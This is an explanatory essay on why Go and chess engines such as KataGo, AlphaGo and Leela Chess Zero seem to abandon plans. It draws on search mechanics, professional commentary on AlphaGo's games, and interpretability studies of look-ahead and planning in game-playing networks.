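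The retained branch gives the engine's play some continuity between turns. If Black attacks and White plays the reply that the search explored most, the branch already holds visits to Black's next move, perhaps another attack, so that move starts the new turn with a lead in visits. If White plays a reply that the search had barely explored, little of the old tree may remain, and the search starts almost from scratch.

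Retained visits are evidence from earlier calculation, and they do not commit the engine to a move as a settled plan commits a person. The selection rule compares all the moves again from the first new playout. If another move does better and collects more visits than the old favourite, the engine switches to it, even if nothing important has happened on the board.

The recent moves in the network's input also connect one turn to the next. KataGo also carries over some corrections to its evaluations. If the network keeps misjudging a local sequence, the search records the error and adjusts later evaluations wherever the same moves and surrounding stones recur. Version 1.16.4, from October 2025, adds an experimental cache that carries tactics the search has found back to earlier positions. It is off by default, according to KataGo's release notes, *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for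 MacOS* (2026).

One setting comes closer to a standing preference by making KataGo slightly less likely to repeat a joseki it has already played in another corner. Its default weight is zero in even games and 0.005 in handicap games, equivalent to about a quarter of a percentage point of winning chance. A programmer chose this preference in advance, so it is not an aim the engine forms during the game.

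The search therefore passes on evaluations, visit counts and corrections, but no separate record of a goal. Anything like a lasting aim would have to come from inside the network, or from the position if the same objective stays attractive turn after turn.

### When a settled choice changes

Egri-Nagy and Törmänen prepared games of KataGo against itself by letting the engine analyse each position continuously and choosing the move by hand when a clear favourite emerged. When several moves looked good, they sometimes restarted the search, and the new search could recommend a different move. This did not surprise them, because they regard the search as randomised.

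The selection rule contains no random draw, but KataGo can still recommend different moves in the same position. Some of this variation comes from the network, since KataGo by default rotates or mirrors the board at random before evaluating it, and the estimates can differ slightly between orientations. KataGo also runs several playouts in parallel, and small timing differences can change the order in which results arrive. These effects may be enough to reverse the ranking of two nearly equal moves, so a different recommendation in such cases is not evidence of a change of purpose.

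They also saw the engine's preferred move change after millions of visits, when the choice had long seemed settled. They attribute the change to a better variation deep in the tree. The selection rule should produce such changes, because its second term keeps sending occasional visits to less-explored moves. If one of those moves finally leads to a strong continuation, its average rises and it gets more visits.

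Egri-Nagy and Törmänen used one technique that made KataGo follow a stored line of play. They let the engine make millions of visits in a position with a forced move, so that nearly all the visits went into one branch. They could then play many moves quickly by following the most visited continuation, until the visits split between two moves of equal value. On a 9 by 9 board, a tree built in the opening lasted almost to the endgame, and until then the engine was playing a line it had worked out in advance. But they noticed that the search could become biased and that the chosen moves were not as good as they looked.

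The move an engine ranks first after more search is not necessarily better than its earlier choice. In *Analysing KataGo*, Husna and Müller (2025) tested version 1.12.4 on endgame puzzles for which an exact solver can identify the winning moves. In the 22 original puzzles, White can win by half a point, often with only one or two winning moves available. A strong KataGo network chose a winning move in 58.2 per cent of attempts without any search and in 73.6 per cent with 100 visits. As Husna and Müller repeatedly doubled the number of visits, up to 102,400, the strong network's success rate rose at first and later fell.

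In one puzzle, KataGo began to choose a winning move after 1,600 visits but switched to a losing one when it searched deeper. In another, it suggested three different losing moves in different searches, and after 25,600 visits nearly all of its search went into one of them. It had favored the only winning move more for a while, then less again. Husna and Müller ran each experiment five times because the results could vary between runs.

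These puzzles are unusually hard for the engine because they contain many small areas of similar value and the margin of victory is the smallest possible. KataGo did better in matches from easier positions, and in one set it kept the win in 90.8 per cent of its games against the solver. The results show that when an engine suddenly turns away from what it was doing, the reason may be an error in its evaluation, with no deeper idea behind the move. They do not show how often a late switch is a mistake in ordinary play.

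### The opponent inside the search

To evaluate its own moves, the engine must predict the replies. It uses the same rule to select Black's and White's moves in the tree, but reverses the evaluations for White so that each side's moves are chosen for exactly the opposite result. Both sides use the same network and the same information. When the engine displays its principal variation, the sequence it rates as most likely for both sides, White's moves are the ones KataGo would look at if it were playing White.

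The engine doesn't try to work out what its opponent intends, but it can still respond to a plan. In the first section's example, Black chased a white group along the right side in order to build towards the bottom. An engine playing White will consider the strong black moves at the bottom that the chase makes possible. It will rate White's prospects as worse in every line where Black gets there first. The engine may well then make its group safe and take the bottom, as a person who had read Black's plan would, but it would do the same even if Black had never thought of the bottom.

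Since June 2023, KataGo's search has used an "optimistic" policy for both sides, which is another way the imagined players differ from real ones. The developers trained this policy mainly on positions where the player to move soon did unexpectedly well, so it favours moves that might turn out better than expected. They estimate that it adds 40 to 90 Elo points, enough to win roughly 56 to 63 per cent of games against the same engine without it.

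They are not certain why it helps, but one of their suggestions concerns how people solve Go problems. An opponent who sees a tactic coming should often give way at once to limit the loss. But to find out whether the tactic works, a player has to examine the line in which the opponent resists as hard as possible. The optimistic policy may steer the search towards these lines. A sequence in the engine's analysis may therefore be a test of an idea rather than a forecast of the players' moves.

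The assumption that both sides are equally strong causes trouble in handicap games. White starts far behind and needs Black to make mistakes, but an opponent as good as the engine would make few. *KataGo new run*, a Go forum post by Wu (as lightvector), explained how a new training method dealt with this. In a small share of self-play games, one side had more playouts but started at a disadvantage in handicap stones or komi. An extra input indicated which side the network was playing. The network learned to play more aggressively with more playouts and more solidly with fewer.

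KataGo's name for the resulting setting is "playout doubling advantage". It ranges from −3 to 3 and counts doublings, so a value of 3 means eight times as many playouts as the opponent has. The search runs as usual, and neither side in the tree loses any playouts. Only the estimates change, because the input marks the player to move as the stronger side on White's turns and the weaker side on Black's. Normally the engine looks for positions that would be favourable if two equal players finished the game. With the setting on, White looks for positions that favour a strong player against a weak one, and Black looks for positions where the weaker player can hold on.

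The effect was visible from the opening. Earlier versions tended to begin handicap games by invading all four corners at the 3–3 point, on the third line from both edges. The new version stopped doing this in handicap games but still tended to play the move in even games. Wu guessed that the invasion might settle the corners too quickly and make the game too easy for the weaker player.

In ordinary play, KataGo adjusts this setting automatically based on the handicap and komi, not on how the opponent plays. It therefore makes the same assumption about the strength of a professional and a beginner who each accept two stones. The weaker side in the training games was also KataGo, which Wu estimates should play at the level of a very strong amateur or better even with few visits. The setting therefore prepares the engine for an opponent who calculates less than it does, rather than for one who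 thinks in plans.

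## Why engine moves look like abandoned plans

KataGo's search keeps evaluations from one turn to the next but keeps no goal, so the search has no plan to abandon. People who watch engines still see them drop attacks, leave corners half finished and give up their own groups. AlphaGo's games are useful for finding out why, because professionals have studied them closely and one of them, Fan Hui, could also look up the program's win rates and the variations it expected.

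### Leaving a sequence early

Nate Morse, an American Go teacher, told Lantz that engines have changed the way people treat joseki. He says that after each move of any pattern, there must be some arrangement of the rest of the board in which a player should stop there. An engine can also begin several standard sequences and mix their order so that the opponent's standard replies work badly together.

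AlphaGo's version of the 3–3 invasion is a well-known example of a plan that looks abandoned. The invader plays inside a corner that the opponent has only loosely claimed and lives there, while the opponent gets a wall facing the rest of the board. The textbook sequence includes extra exchanges that secure the corner but also strengthen the wall, and players long thought it unsuitable for the opening. *Innovations of AlphaGo* (Baker and Fan, 2017) explains that AlphaGo left these exchanges out. This makes the corner slightly less safe, but the wall is weaker, and the invader can still escape along the side or finish the sequence later. Someone who expects the textbook sequence may think AlphaGo gave up on its plan partway, but stopping early is a way to take the corner while giving the opponent less.

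A harder case comes from a game AlphaGo played against itself in February 2016, which Fan analysed in *AlphaGo vs AlphaGo* with the world champions Gu Li and Zhou Ruiyang. White had two stones in a row at the top, and the three professionals expected White to extend the row before Black could bend around its front, a bend that players learn early to value highly. At move 34, White invaded the bottom instead. Fan writes that nobody would find such a tenuki (a move played elsewhere) in a game between professionals, and Zhou insisted that he would have extended.

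But Black didn't take the point at the top either. Fan's analysis suggests it was worth less than it looked, because after Black bends around the stones, White lives with some territory and the weaknesses in Black's shape limit what Black gains. So White valued that point less than the professionals did, but had not given up on the top. Black's ignoring the point too adds little support for this, since the same network played both sides.

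### Deserting a group or a territory

Near the end of AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, Lee threatened its territory at the top. AlphaGo, playing Black, let him have some of it and secured points in the centre. Anders Kierulf, who develops the Go program SmartGo and watched the game with two professional commentaries, writes in *AlphaGo Don't Care* (2016) that "points are points", wherever they are on the board. AlphaGo had built a large framework and stayed flexible about which part of it would become territory. An opponent who inferred that Black wanted the top would have read the aim too narrowly. The broader inference that Black wanted enough points somewhere would also have fitted the later moves, but it would have helped much less in choosing a reply.

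An engine can also sacrifice a whole group. In another self-play game, White gave up a group to take the offensive in the centre. Michael Redmond, an American professional of the highest rank, calls this a surprising sacrifice in the American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo-AlphaGo Game 2; Fighting throughout, a surprising sacrifice, a final huge ko* (2017).

The fifth game against Lee shows how hard it can be to tell a sacrifice from a blunder. AlphaGo, playing White, seemed to be winning a fight, and Fan writes in *Challenge Match* that many live commentators had already found a problem for Black. At move 58 AlphaGo made an exchange that killed its own group, yet Fan found in the data that its win rate had barely changed. White's next move, 60, was very large. Black's previous answer to it no longer worked, because White could now use that answer to revive the dead stones. By move 68 White's win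 rate was above 70 per cent, up from 56 per cent at move 26. Fan suggests that this may have been the compensation White was looking for.

During game 5, DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, tweeted that AlphaGo had made a bad mistake early on because "it didn't know a known tesuji" (a clever local tactic). *Part 10 review of game 5 AlphaGo* (2016) quotes the tweet and adds that this tactic occurs frequently in the human games AlphaGo had trained on. The World Economic Forum (2016) quotes Redmond as saying that move 48, ten moves before the group died, looked like a mistake. Redmond thought the error lost only about five points, according to the British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match*. Hassabis later allowed, in the company's summary *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016), that the move could have been "a creative and effective new move".

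These accounts can both be right. AlphaGo may have misread the fight and then made good use of the remaining stones. In that case, the compensation was real but the sacrifice was unplanned. The steady win rate does not show whether the sacrifice was planned, because it would also have stayed steady if the network had never counted the group as alive.

### Winning by half a point

In May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the world's top player, by half a point, the smallest possible margin. Hassabis explained at the press conference that AlphaGo always maximises its probability of winning rather than the size of the win (VentureBeat, *Google's AlphaGo barely beat the top Go player because it avoids risks*, 2017). Go players call the resulting moves slack. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen recall that people first took these moves for mistakes, then realised that the network does not favour efficient moves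 once a win is secure.

Suppose AlphaGo, playing Black, has been attacking and expects to win by 12.5 points. Continuing the attack would keep that margin, but the attack could fail, so the chance of winning is 94 per cent. A quiet repair move would reduce the margin to 1.5 points but raise the chance of winning to 97 per cent. AlphaGo compares only the chances of winning, so it makes the repair. White sees Black, who had been fighting for territory, give up eleven points for no visible reason.

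KataGo also counts the score, with the weight of 0.4 that Wu used for most of the training:

| | Repair | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning | 97% | 94% |
| Margin of a win | 1.5 points | 12.5 points |
| Win part of the utility | 0.97 − 0.03 = 0.94 | 0.94 − 0.06 = 0.88 |
| Score part | −0.13 | 0 |
| Total | 0.81 | 0.88 |

The score term compares each result with the 12.5 points that the network predicted at the start of the search. A win by 1.5 falls 11 points short, which lowers its value by 0.13. That is more than the repair move's 0.06 lead in winning chances, so KataGo continues the attack. Including the size of the defeats, which the table leaves out, would lower both totals a little without changing their order. If the attack's chance of winning fell below about 90.5 per cent, KataGo would repair too, so the score term makes slack moves rarer but does not rule out giving up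 points for safety.

Morse says KataGo no longer plays slack moves. But according to Egri-Nagy and Törmänen, most engines choose moves by their winning chance, and two games in which they suspect cheating appear to show the resulting slack play. In one, White made almost no mistakes until move 86, when White's winning chance reached 98 per cent. After that, White's moves lost points while the chance stayed at 99 per cent. In the other, Black lost an average of 0.16 points per move until move 61, then played more sloppily. By comparison, two strong players whom Egri-Nagy and Törmänen believe to be honest lost about 0.65 points per move on average. Nobody knows for certain whether the suspects used an engine or, if so, which one.

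An extreme case occurred at the event in China where Ke Jie lost to DeepMind's AlphaGo, which also played a team of five professionals. Late in the team game, the professionals tried a tricky move that might have gained a point or two. AlphaGo gave them much more than that, because it was so far ahead that the points made no difference.

The engine keeps the same aim throughout each of these games, which is to win, but its opponent assumes that it is trying to win by a lot. An observer who knows this can even use a slack move to judge how the engine rates its chances. In the fifth game against Lee, AlphaGo left its centre unprotected, made some exchanges at the bottom and then played a solid jump at move 100. Fan concluded that it must have rated its chances very highly, and its win rate at that stage was indeed between 84 and 86 per cent.

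### Purposes that show only later

Move 37 of AlphaGo's second game against Lee was a shoulder hit, a move played diagonally above an enemy stone to press it down towards the edge. Players usually make this move closer to the edge, but AlphaGo played it on the fifth line. That lets the opponent take territory along the fourth line, which most professionals considered too generous. Fan Hui was also puzzled, but after about ten seconds he saw how the move connected with the earlier ones.

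According to Kierulf, AlphaGo's earlier moves on that part of the board had also looked wrong. At move 13 it skipped the extension at the bottom that professionals always play first. At move 15 it played a peep (a threat to cut), which people normally save until much later. Move 29 and the shoulder hit then made these stones work together, and AlphaGo ended up with ten points of territory there.

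People missed the purpose of move 37 at first, but that does not mean AlphaGo was already planning it at move 13. Lee made twelve moves in between, any of which could have changed the position. It is at least as likely that the early moves left several possibilities open and move 37 made good use of one. Later analysis supports the move itself. In AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), KataGo would have made one other exchange first and then played the same move.

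There is better evidence of a long-range purpose in the first game of the match, because somebody checked the engine's records. Fairbairn's *O Meien on AlphaGo* summarises a book by O Meien, a professional who has won several titles. Black had just approached White's corner in the lower left. AlphaGo, as White, ignored this and played a solid move at move 80 to repair a weakness elsewhere. O said that almost no human would play it. He reasoned that Black would have exploited the weakness at once if that were possible, so the repair could wait and White should have answered in the corner.

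O then looked in AlphaGo's log. The engine's analysis showed that White could let Black play twice in the corner, answer there without losing the initiative, and then strike at move 102. O was surprised at how early this strike appeared in the log. Japanese players call such a target a *nerai*, something a player lies in wait for, which is close to a plan in the everyday sense.

The repair move may have had a simpler justification too. Bill Spight, a regular contributor to the same forum, compared the game with analysis by Facebook's engine ELF, which rated an immediate attempt to exploit the weakness as the right move for Black at move 79. If ELF was right, White's move 80 correctly removed a real threat, regardless of any later plan. Another player in the discussion criticised Lee's move 79 as inconsistent with his move 77, so people evidently see abandoned plans in each other's games as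 well.

Morse describes a similar experience with KataGo. He was studying a game it had played against itself and thought it had overlooked a tesuji that came up some 50 moves later and decided the game by two points. The person who had run the game still had the engine's figures, which showed that KataGo had played towards the tesuji because its search rated this as the most complicated way to try to avoid losing by a point. Morse's first explanation fitted every move, and only the figures showed that it was wrong.

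### Mistakes and chance

Some moves look pointless because they are pointless. In the fourth game, Lee's unexpected move 78 turned the fight in the centre. NPR's *After three losses, master Go player scores a win against computer* (2016) quotes two tweets in which Hassabis said that AlphaGo went wrong with its reply at move 79, when its value network still gave it about a 70 per cent chance of winning, and that this estimate dived only at move 87. For eight moves, AlphaGo went on playing as if it were ahead. If it was following a plan, Lee had refuted that plan well before the estimate fell.

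AlphaGo's play then got much worse. Kierulf (2016), in *Wishful Thinking*, singles out moves 87 and 161, threats that Lee could easily answer and that only lost AlphaGo points or future chances. He attributes these moves to the way the search averages its results. The search finds the correct answer to such a threat, but the average also includes some visits to lines where the opponent plays elsewhere and the threat succeeds.

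This matters mainly when the engine is losing, as some invented figures illustrate. Suppose an ordinary move gives the engine a 10 per cent chance of winning, while a useless threat gives it 8 per cent if the opponent answers and 90 per cent if not. If 5 of every 100 visits go to lines where the opponent ignores the threat, its average is 0.95 × 8 + 0.05 × 90 = 12.1 per cent, and the engine prefers it to the ordinary move. Now suppose the engine is ahead, with 70 per cent for an ordinary move, 68 per cent after an answered threat and 95 per cent after an ignored one. The threat then averages about 69.4 per cent, and the engine plays the ordinary move. With enough visits, the search should concentrate on the correct answer and the threat's average should fall towards its true value, but in a hopeless position there are few better moves to choose instead.

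Not every wasteful move fits one of these patterns. In the self-play game that Fan analysed with Gu and Zhou, White's move 126 gave up territory for nothing, and Fan says it must count as a mistake. White was slightly behind, with a win rate of roughly 45 per cent, so neither a safe lead nor a hopeless position explains the move.

Researchers can count such errors with an exact solver like the one Husna and Müller used. With 500 visits per move, KataGo had a success rate of 90.8 per cent against the solver, so it lost about one in eleven games that perfect play would have won. In an easier set of positions, it won every game.

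Husna and Müller also distinguished moves that keep the win from moves that gain the most locally. In 345 of the easier positions, KataGo with 100 visits always played a winning move, but only 73.8 per cent of its moves were also the best locally. It often played a simple capture worth slightly less. A strong human player usually takes endgame moves in order of size, so about a quarter of these moves would look odd, although none lost the game.

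Chance plays a smaller part. It can decide between two nearly equal moves, but it does not explain every strange move. Morse thinks it "astoundingly unlikely" that randomness alone produced KataGo's odd third move in its first 2026 game against Shin Jin-seo, the world's top player.

### Do the explanations predict anything?

Professionals have explained many of AlphaGo's strange moves in ordinary strategic terms, and these moves don't abandon an earlier plan. In one game it played six stones in a row along the second line, where according to a Go saying "there is only defeat". Baker and Fan point out that these stones kept White's groups apart, and that AlphaGo then wore down White's influence from both ends. O Meien approved of AlphaGo's tenth move in the first game against Lee, an approach on a side where Black was already strong. In the sequence that followed, one of Black's stones took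 no part in the fighting, which a professional counts against Black. A British amateur recalled that the Korean champion Lee Chang-ho had once used a similar idea.

A good explanation of a past move may not help predict the next one. Fan, Gu and Zhou spent several hours on White's move 136 in the self-play game, which seemed to give away points. They eventually found that it allowed White to save three stones in an important variation. Then Zhou noticed that Black could insert one extra move and capture the stones after all. They looked again and decided that White would do well even if the stones died, so the move was still good, but for a completely different reason. The win rates had begun to shift only when the move appeared, as though neither copy of AlphaGo had foreseen it.

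Fan says of an earlier position that "no matter the move, there is some way to make it work". He means this as praise for the game, but it is also a reason to be wary of commentary, since a commentator may be able to justify whatever move was played. Baker and Fan show AlphaGo building influence across the whole board in one game and giving it away in another, and say that the value of influence depends on context. Their explanation is no doubt right, but an opponent can't use it to predict which AlphaGo will do.

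After studying the self-play games for four months, Redmond said in Nextgov's *The AI That Has Nothing to Learn From Humans* that people learn and discuss Go through stories, and that it was very hard to "attach a story" to some of AlphaGo's opening moves. Professionals were already copying AlphaGo's early 3–3 invasion in tournaments, but without consistent success, perhaps because they did not know how best to follow it up.

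Several forecasts in the commentaries failed. Fan's group expected White to extend at move 34, and O expected a reply in the corner at move 80. These failures make the professionals look worse at prediction than they probably were, since commentators have more reason to write about a surprising move than an expected one. Some of their observations do seem to help with prediction, such as Fan's observation that AlphaGo often answers a certain local shape by attaching a stone.

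Predicting an engine's exact moves may be too much to ask, since even AlphaGo could not always do it when it played itself. Before move 100 of the same game, the copy playing Black predicted that White would cut in the centre, but White attacked a weak point in Black's shape instead. For each position of the game with move 37, Egri-Nagy and Törmänen compared the move that KataGo's network rated highest on its own with the engine's choice after a search of 100,000 visits. Even with their best network, the two matched in only 123 of 212 positions, or 58 per cent. A person who always predicted that network's top-rated move would therefore be wrong about four in ten of the engine's choices. An explanation of the engine's moves in terms of aims can reasonably be judged on broader predictions, such as which part of the board the engine will fight over next.

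### Telling the causes apart

With an engine that anybody can run, such as KataGo, a player can investigate a surprising move directly:

1. Return to the position before the move and let the engine search it. Note the score lead, winning chance and number of visits for the move it played and for the move the opponent expected.
2. If the expected move has few visits, play it on the board and let the engine analyse the result for equally long. An estimate of 51 per cent from 14 visits may change a good deal after 5,000.
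3. Repeat the search several times, then with many more visits.
4. Go back to the engine's previous turn and check whether the expected move was part of its principal variation.

The score lead is a better measure of how much a move loses than the winning chance. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen note that a one-point loss might shift the winning chance by 5 percentage points early in the game and by 50 near the end. But recognising slack play requires the winning chance, so the comparison should include both.

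| What the analysis shows | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The two moves are nearly equal, and their order changes between runs | Chance |
| The expected move is clearly worse, because another area is worth more | A sequence left early or a group given up at a profit |
| The expected move gains more points, but the winning chance is the same or lower | A slack move |
| The surprising move looks best only after a long search | A purpose the human missed |
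| The expected move is better on both measures, and a longer search confirms it | An error |

The fourth step helps to distinguish a plan that changed from one that never existed. If the expected move was in the principal variation a turn earlier and has since lost value, the engine has changed course, which is the closest its search comes to dropping a plan. If the move was never in the variation, the plan probably existed only in the opponent's reading. Only the first few moves of the variation are useful evidence for this. As dfan explains in *Why humans fail against AI*, the search spends less and less time on the later moves, and chess players have learned to ignore them.

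Longer searches are not always more reliable. In the endgame puzzle where KataGo switched from a winning move to a losing one, it gave high estimates to both winning and losing moves, so comparing the estimates would not have shown which moves won. An engine cannot reliably check positions that its own network misjudges. A better check is a second engine with a different network, or an exact solver in the few endgames where one works.

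Nobody outside DeepMind can run these steps on AlphaGo, because the company never released it. KataGo also favors move 37, which is good evidence that the move was strong, but the two engines may favor it for different reasons.

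## Whether the network contains plans

KataGo's search doesn't carry a goal from one turn to the next, so any lasting goal would have to come from the network or arise again from each position. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen thought networks unlikely to contain plans. They based this on the players' reports and on a more general view that deep learning systems are "model-blind, purely associative", whereas people can reason about causes and effects.

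Researchers have since looked inside several game-playing networks. Most of the evidence about future moves comes from chess puzzles and Sokoban, a one-player game about pushing boxes. The few studies of Go networks examined other questions.

### Probes and interventions

A network processes a position in a series of layers. Each layer produces a large set of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next. Training doesn't label these numbers, so researchers have to find out what they stand for.

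One tool is a probe, a small model that predicts a particular property from a network's activations. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a Go network represents that a white group is under attack. The researcher labels thousands of positions, runs the network on each, and trains the probe to predict the label from one layer's activations. If the probe is accurate on new positions, that layer probably contains the information.

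The probe might also be computing the answer itself, since the activations usually preserve much of the board. To guard against this, researchers keep the probe simple and compare it with a control, such as a probe on a network with random weights. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022), a study of an AlphaZero network for the board game Hex, used a control in which every board's cells were rearranged by the same rule. Only the amount by which the probe outperformed this control counted as evidence that the answer came from the network.

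Even a good probe cannot show that the network uses the information. To test that, researchers use a causal intervention: they change some activations while the network runs and check whether its output changes. They can set the activations to zero (ablation), replace them with those from a slightly different position (patching), or add a pattern that pushes the network towards some property (steering). If erasing the information about the attack never changes the network's move, the network was not relying on it.

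### What researchers have found in Go networks

Go commentary can supply labels for probes. In *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, Tomlin, He and Klein (2022) used 9,524 games that volunteers, from amateurs to professionals, had reviewed move by move for other players. They picked the 30 most common Go terms in the comments and trained probes to predict, from a network's activations, whether the comment on a position would contain each term. They probed two networks, one that had learned by imitating recorded games and one, Facebook's ELF OpenGo, that had learned by reinforcement, much like AlphaGo Zero.

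The score for each term is the chance that the probe ranks a random position whose comment contains the term higher than a random position whose comment does not. Random guessing would score 0.5. The probes scored 0.91 on both networks for "pincer", an attack on a stone that has approached a corner, and 0.87 for "joseki". They scored 0.80 for "ko" on the imitating network and 0.86 on ELF, but only about 0.65 for "cut" on either. Simple patterns such as walls were easiest to read from the early layers, and the commentators' terms from the later ones.

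ELF did slightly better on most terms, so a network does not seem to need human games to develop something close to human concepts. But a term like "pincer" describes a move or a formation, not what a player hopes to achieve with it over the next ten moves. Tomlin and colleagues also made no causal claims, so the networks may contain these concepts without using them to choose moves.

*Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (Du and colleagues, 2023) describes interventions on a Go network. Du and colleagues wanted to study ladders, so they chose Leela Zero over KataGo, which receives information about ladders in its input. The string chased in a ladder dies at the edge of the board unless a stone further along its diagonal path, called a ladder breaker, saves it. Whether to start a ladder therefore depends on a stone that may matter only many moves later. Du and colleagues found that a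 very small part of the network was responsible for evaluating ladder breakers, and that one channel (a single map of activations over the board) was overwhelmingly important. This channel appeared about as early in the network as it could.

So Leela Zero's move can depend on the distant outcome of a sequence. This doesn't show that the network represents the sequence, because it might just have learned that a stone on the diagonal is bad for the attacker. Du and colleagues also asked whether a network trained to match the results of a search has to search internally. The ladder result doesn't settle that question.

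Other evidence suggests that Go networks rely heavily on rules of thumb. A commenter on the article pointed to positions where Leela Zero cannot detect that a large group is one move from capture, and concluded that such networks learn "heuristics on top of heuristics". In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu gives the example of a rule that distinguishes real eyes from false ones by counting the opponent's stones at the four diagonal points. The rule works for ordinary groups but fails for groups that loop back on themselves, which neural networks also misjudge.

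Work on KataGo itself has concentrated on how it evaluates positions. *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game* (2023) breaks down the output of KataGo's value network into contributions from combinations of stones. A fairly small number of combinations accounted for the output, but most involved many stones, which makes them hard for a person to interpret. These results help explain why KataGo rates a position highly, but they are little help in predicting its next moves.

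### Future moves in a chess network

The best evidence of look-ahead inside a network comes from Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine trained in a similar way to the Go engine Leela Zero. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur et al., 2024) studies the engine's policy network alone, with tree search switched off. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can examine what it stores at a particular square.

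Jenner and colleagues began with 900,000 chess puzzles, each with a single winning first move. They kept about 22,500 that the network solved but a weaker version of it did not, since these were the most likely to need look-ahead. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. If the network chooses the knight move by looking ahead, its internal activity should already contain some information about the rook's later move to h4.

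The first line of evidence came from patching. The researchers made a small change to each puzzle that altered the network's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network. They then copied activations from the changed position into the original one, one square at a time, and measured the effect in log odds:

log odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

At the tenth layer, patching the square where the player's *next* move would land (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds that the network gives the correct move by 1.88 on average. That is enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. For comparison, the researchers took the largest effect from any other square in each puzzle, leaving out the first move's destination and the square they had changed, and even this averaged only 0.55.

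Next, the researchers traced how the information moves. A transformer has components called attention heads, which copy information between squares. One head often copied this information from the later move's destination to the first move's destination, from h4 to g6 in the example. Cutting this connection, one of about 1.5 million, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Other heads follow the way particular pieces move. When the researchers stopped the matching heads from passing on the consequences of the later move, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of the puzzles they tested.

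Given the destination of the first move, a probe trained on the network predicted the square of the player's next move correctly 92 per cent of the time. The same kind of probe on a randomly initialised network was right 15 per cent of the time.

Together these results make a strong case, because the probe finds the future move and the interventions show that the network uses information stored on the square where that move will land. But the puzzles were unusual in that each had one best line and the network had solved all of them. In 83 per cent, the opponent's reply also landed on the same square as the first move, typically to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the other 17 per cent. Jenner and colleagues do not claim that the network looks ahead in every position, and they did not test whether it compares different lines.

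Cruz (2025) took up that question in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*. Jenner and colleagues had studied the third move, counting both sides' moves, and Cruz extended the analysis to the fifth and seventh. The probe's accuracy fell with distance. For the seventh move it was low, though still better than on a random network, so seven moves seems to be close to the limit of the network's look-ahead.

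To test whether the network considers alternatives, Cruz selected 609 puzzles with two good first moves, each of which the network chose about half the time. Patching the square of a later move in one line often made the network more likely to play the first move of the other. This would be expected if the network weighs the two lines against each other, and it suggests that the network's computation is closer to search than the original study could show.

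How the network looks ahead varies considerably with the type of position. The head that Jenner and colleagues identified matters most when the line ends in checkmate, while another is more active in lines that don't. The same head responds to a pattern of captures whether it occurs in the first three moves or two moves later, which suggests a reusable mechanism. Cruz concludes that the experiments cannot settle whether this is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching. The distinction may matter less than it seems for predicting the network's moves, because a mechanism that recognises patterns in future moves and uses them to choose the present one is looking ahead, even if it fails on unfamiliar patterns.

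### When the network finds a move and does not play it

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found a complication in the same chess network. They worked out which move the network would choose if it stopped after each layer. In many puzzles, a middle layer favoured the winning move but the final output favoured another. They call these "forgotten puzzles". Using nearly the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 of them, compared with 23,601 puzzles that the network solved.

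Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier experiments in these positions and found that look-ahead works much as usual, so a failure of look-ahead probably isn't the explanation. A probe could find the player's next move in up to 79 per cent of forgotten puzzles, compared with 90 per cent of solved ones. Cutting the connection between the two squares still made the correct first move less likely.

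The correct move in a forgotten puzzle is usually a check or a capture, and 87 per cent of the winning lines involve a sacrifice. The network plays a quiet move instead in 68 per cent of cases. Sandmann and colleagues measured how each layer's preferences affect features such as king safety, and found that the last layers increasingly favour safe play. When they steered the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change gained 519 solutions and lost 129, so the preference for safety sometimes helps.

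Suppose the network can win by sacrificing a piece and has been preparing to do so. It represents the winning continuation, but then plays a quiet defensive move. An opponent who sees only the moves will probably conclude that the network either missed the sacrifice or abandoned it. But the network did represent the sacrifice, and it played the defensive move because parts of the same calculation conflicted, not because it changed its mind.

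The complete engine is less prone to this. Given enough search, it solved forgotten puzzles, although the network's final preference meant it had to search longer. The search that produces the network's training data would also have put an average of 93 per cent of its visits on the correct move, so the training objective does not favour the quiet move. Sandmann and colleagues suspect that caution helps in most training positions and carries over to rare ones where it doesn't. They found forgotten puzzles in several versions of the network, but ran the causal experiments on only one. Nobody has shown the same thing in a Go network.

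### Plans that last in Sokoban

The chess studies concern the choice of a single move. Sokoban is more relevant to whether a network forms plans that last over several moves. The player pushes boxes around a small grid onto marked targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so a careless push may make the puzzle unsolvable, and a good player has to think well ahead.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that learned the puzzle game Sokoban by trial and error, with no tree search and no built-in simulator. Unlike KataGo's network, it has a memory that it carries from step to step. They count an agent as planning if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets the result influence what it does.

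Some probes were trained to predict, for each square of the grid, whether a box would later leave that square and in which direction. Others predicted how the player would next enter the square. Drawn as arrows on the grid, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to particular targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some examples, the network began with an obvious route and replaced it with a longer one when it turned out to be blocked. In others, it reassigned a box to a different target. Forcing the player to stand still for five steps at the start gave the network time to improve its plan.

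Bush and colleagues then tried to make the network follow a different plan. They designed levels with a short route, which the network normally took, and a long one. They changed the network's activations to mark the short route as unused and the long one as the way to go. Depending on the layer they changed, the player walked the long way in 90 to 99 per cent of attempts. It pushed a box the long way in 56 to 81 per cent. Control changes of similar size succeeded in at most 34 per cent of attempts on average. The arrows therefore describe something that guides the network's behaviour.

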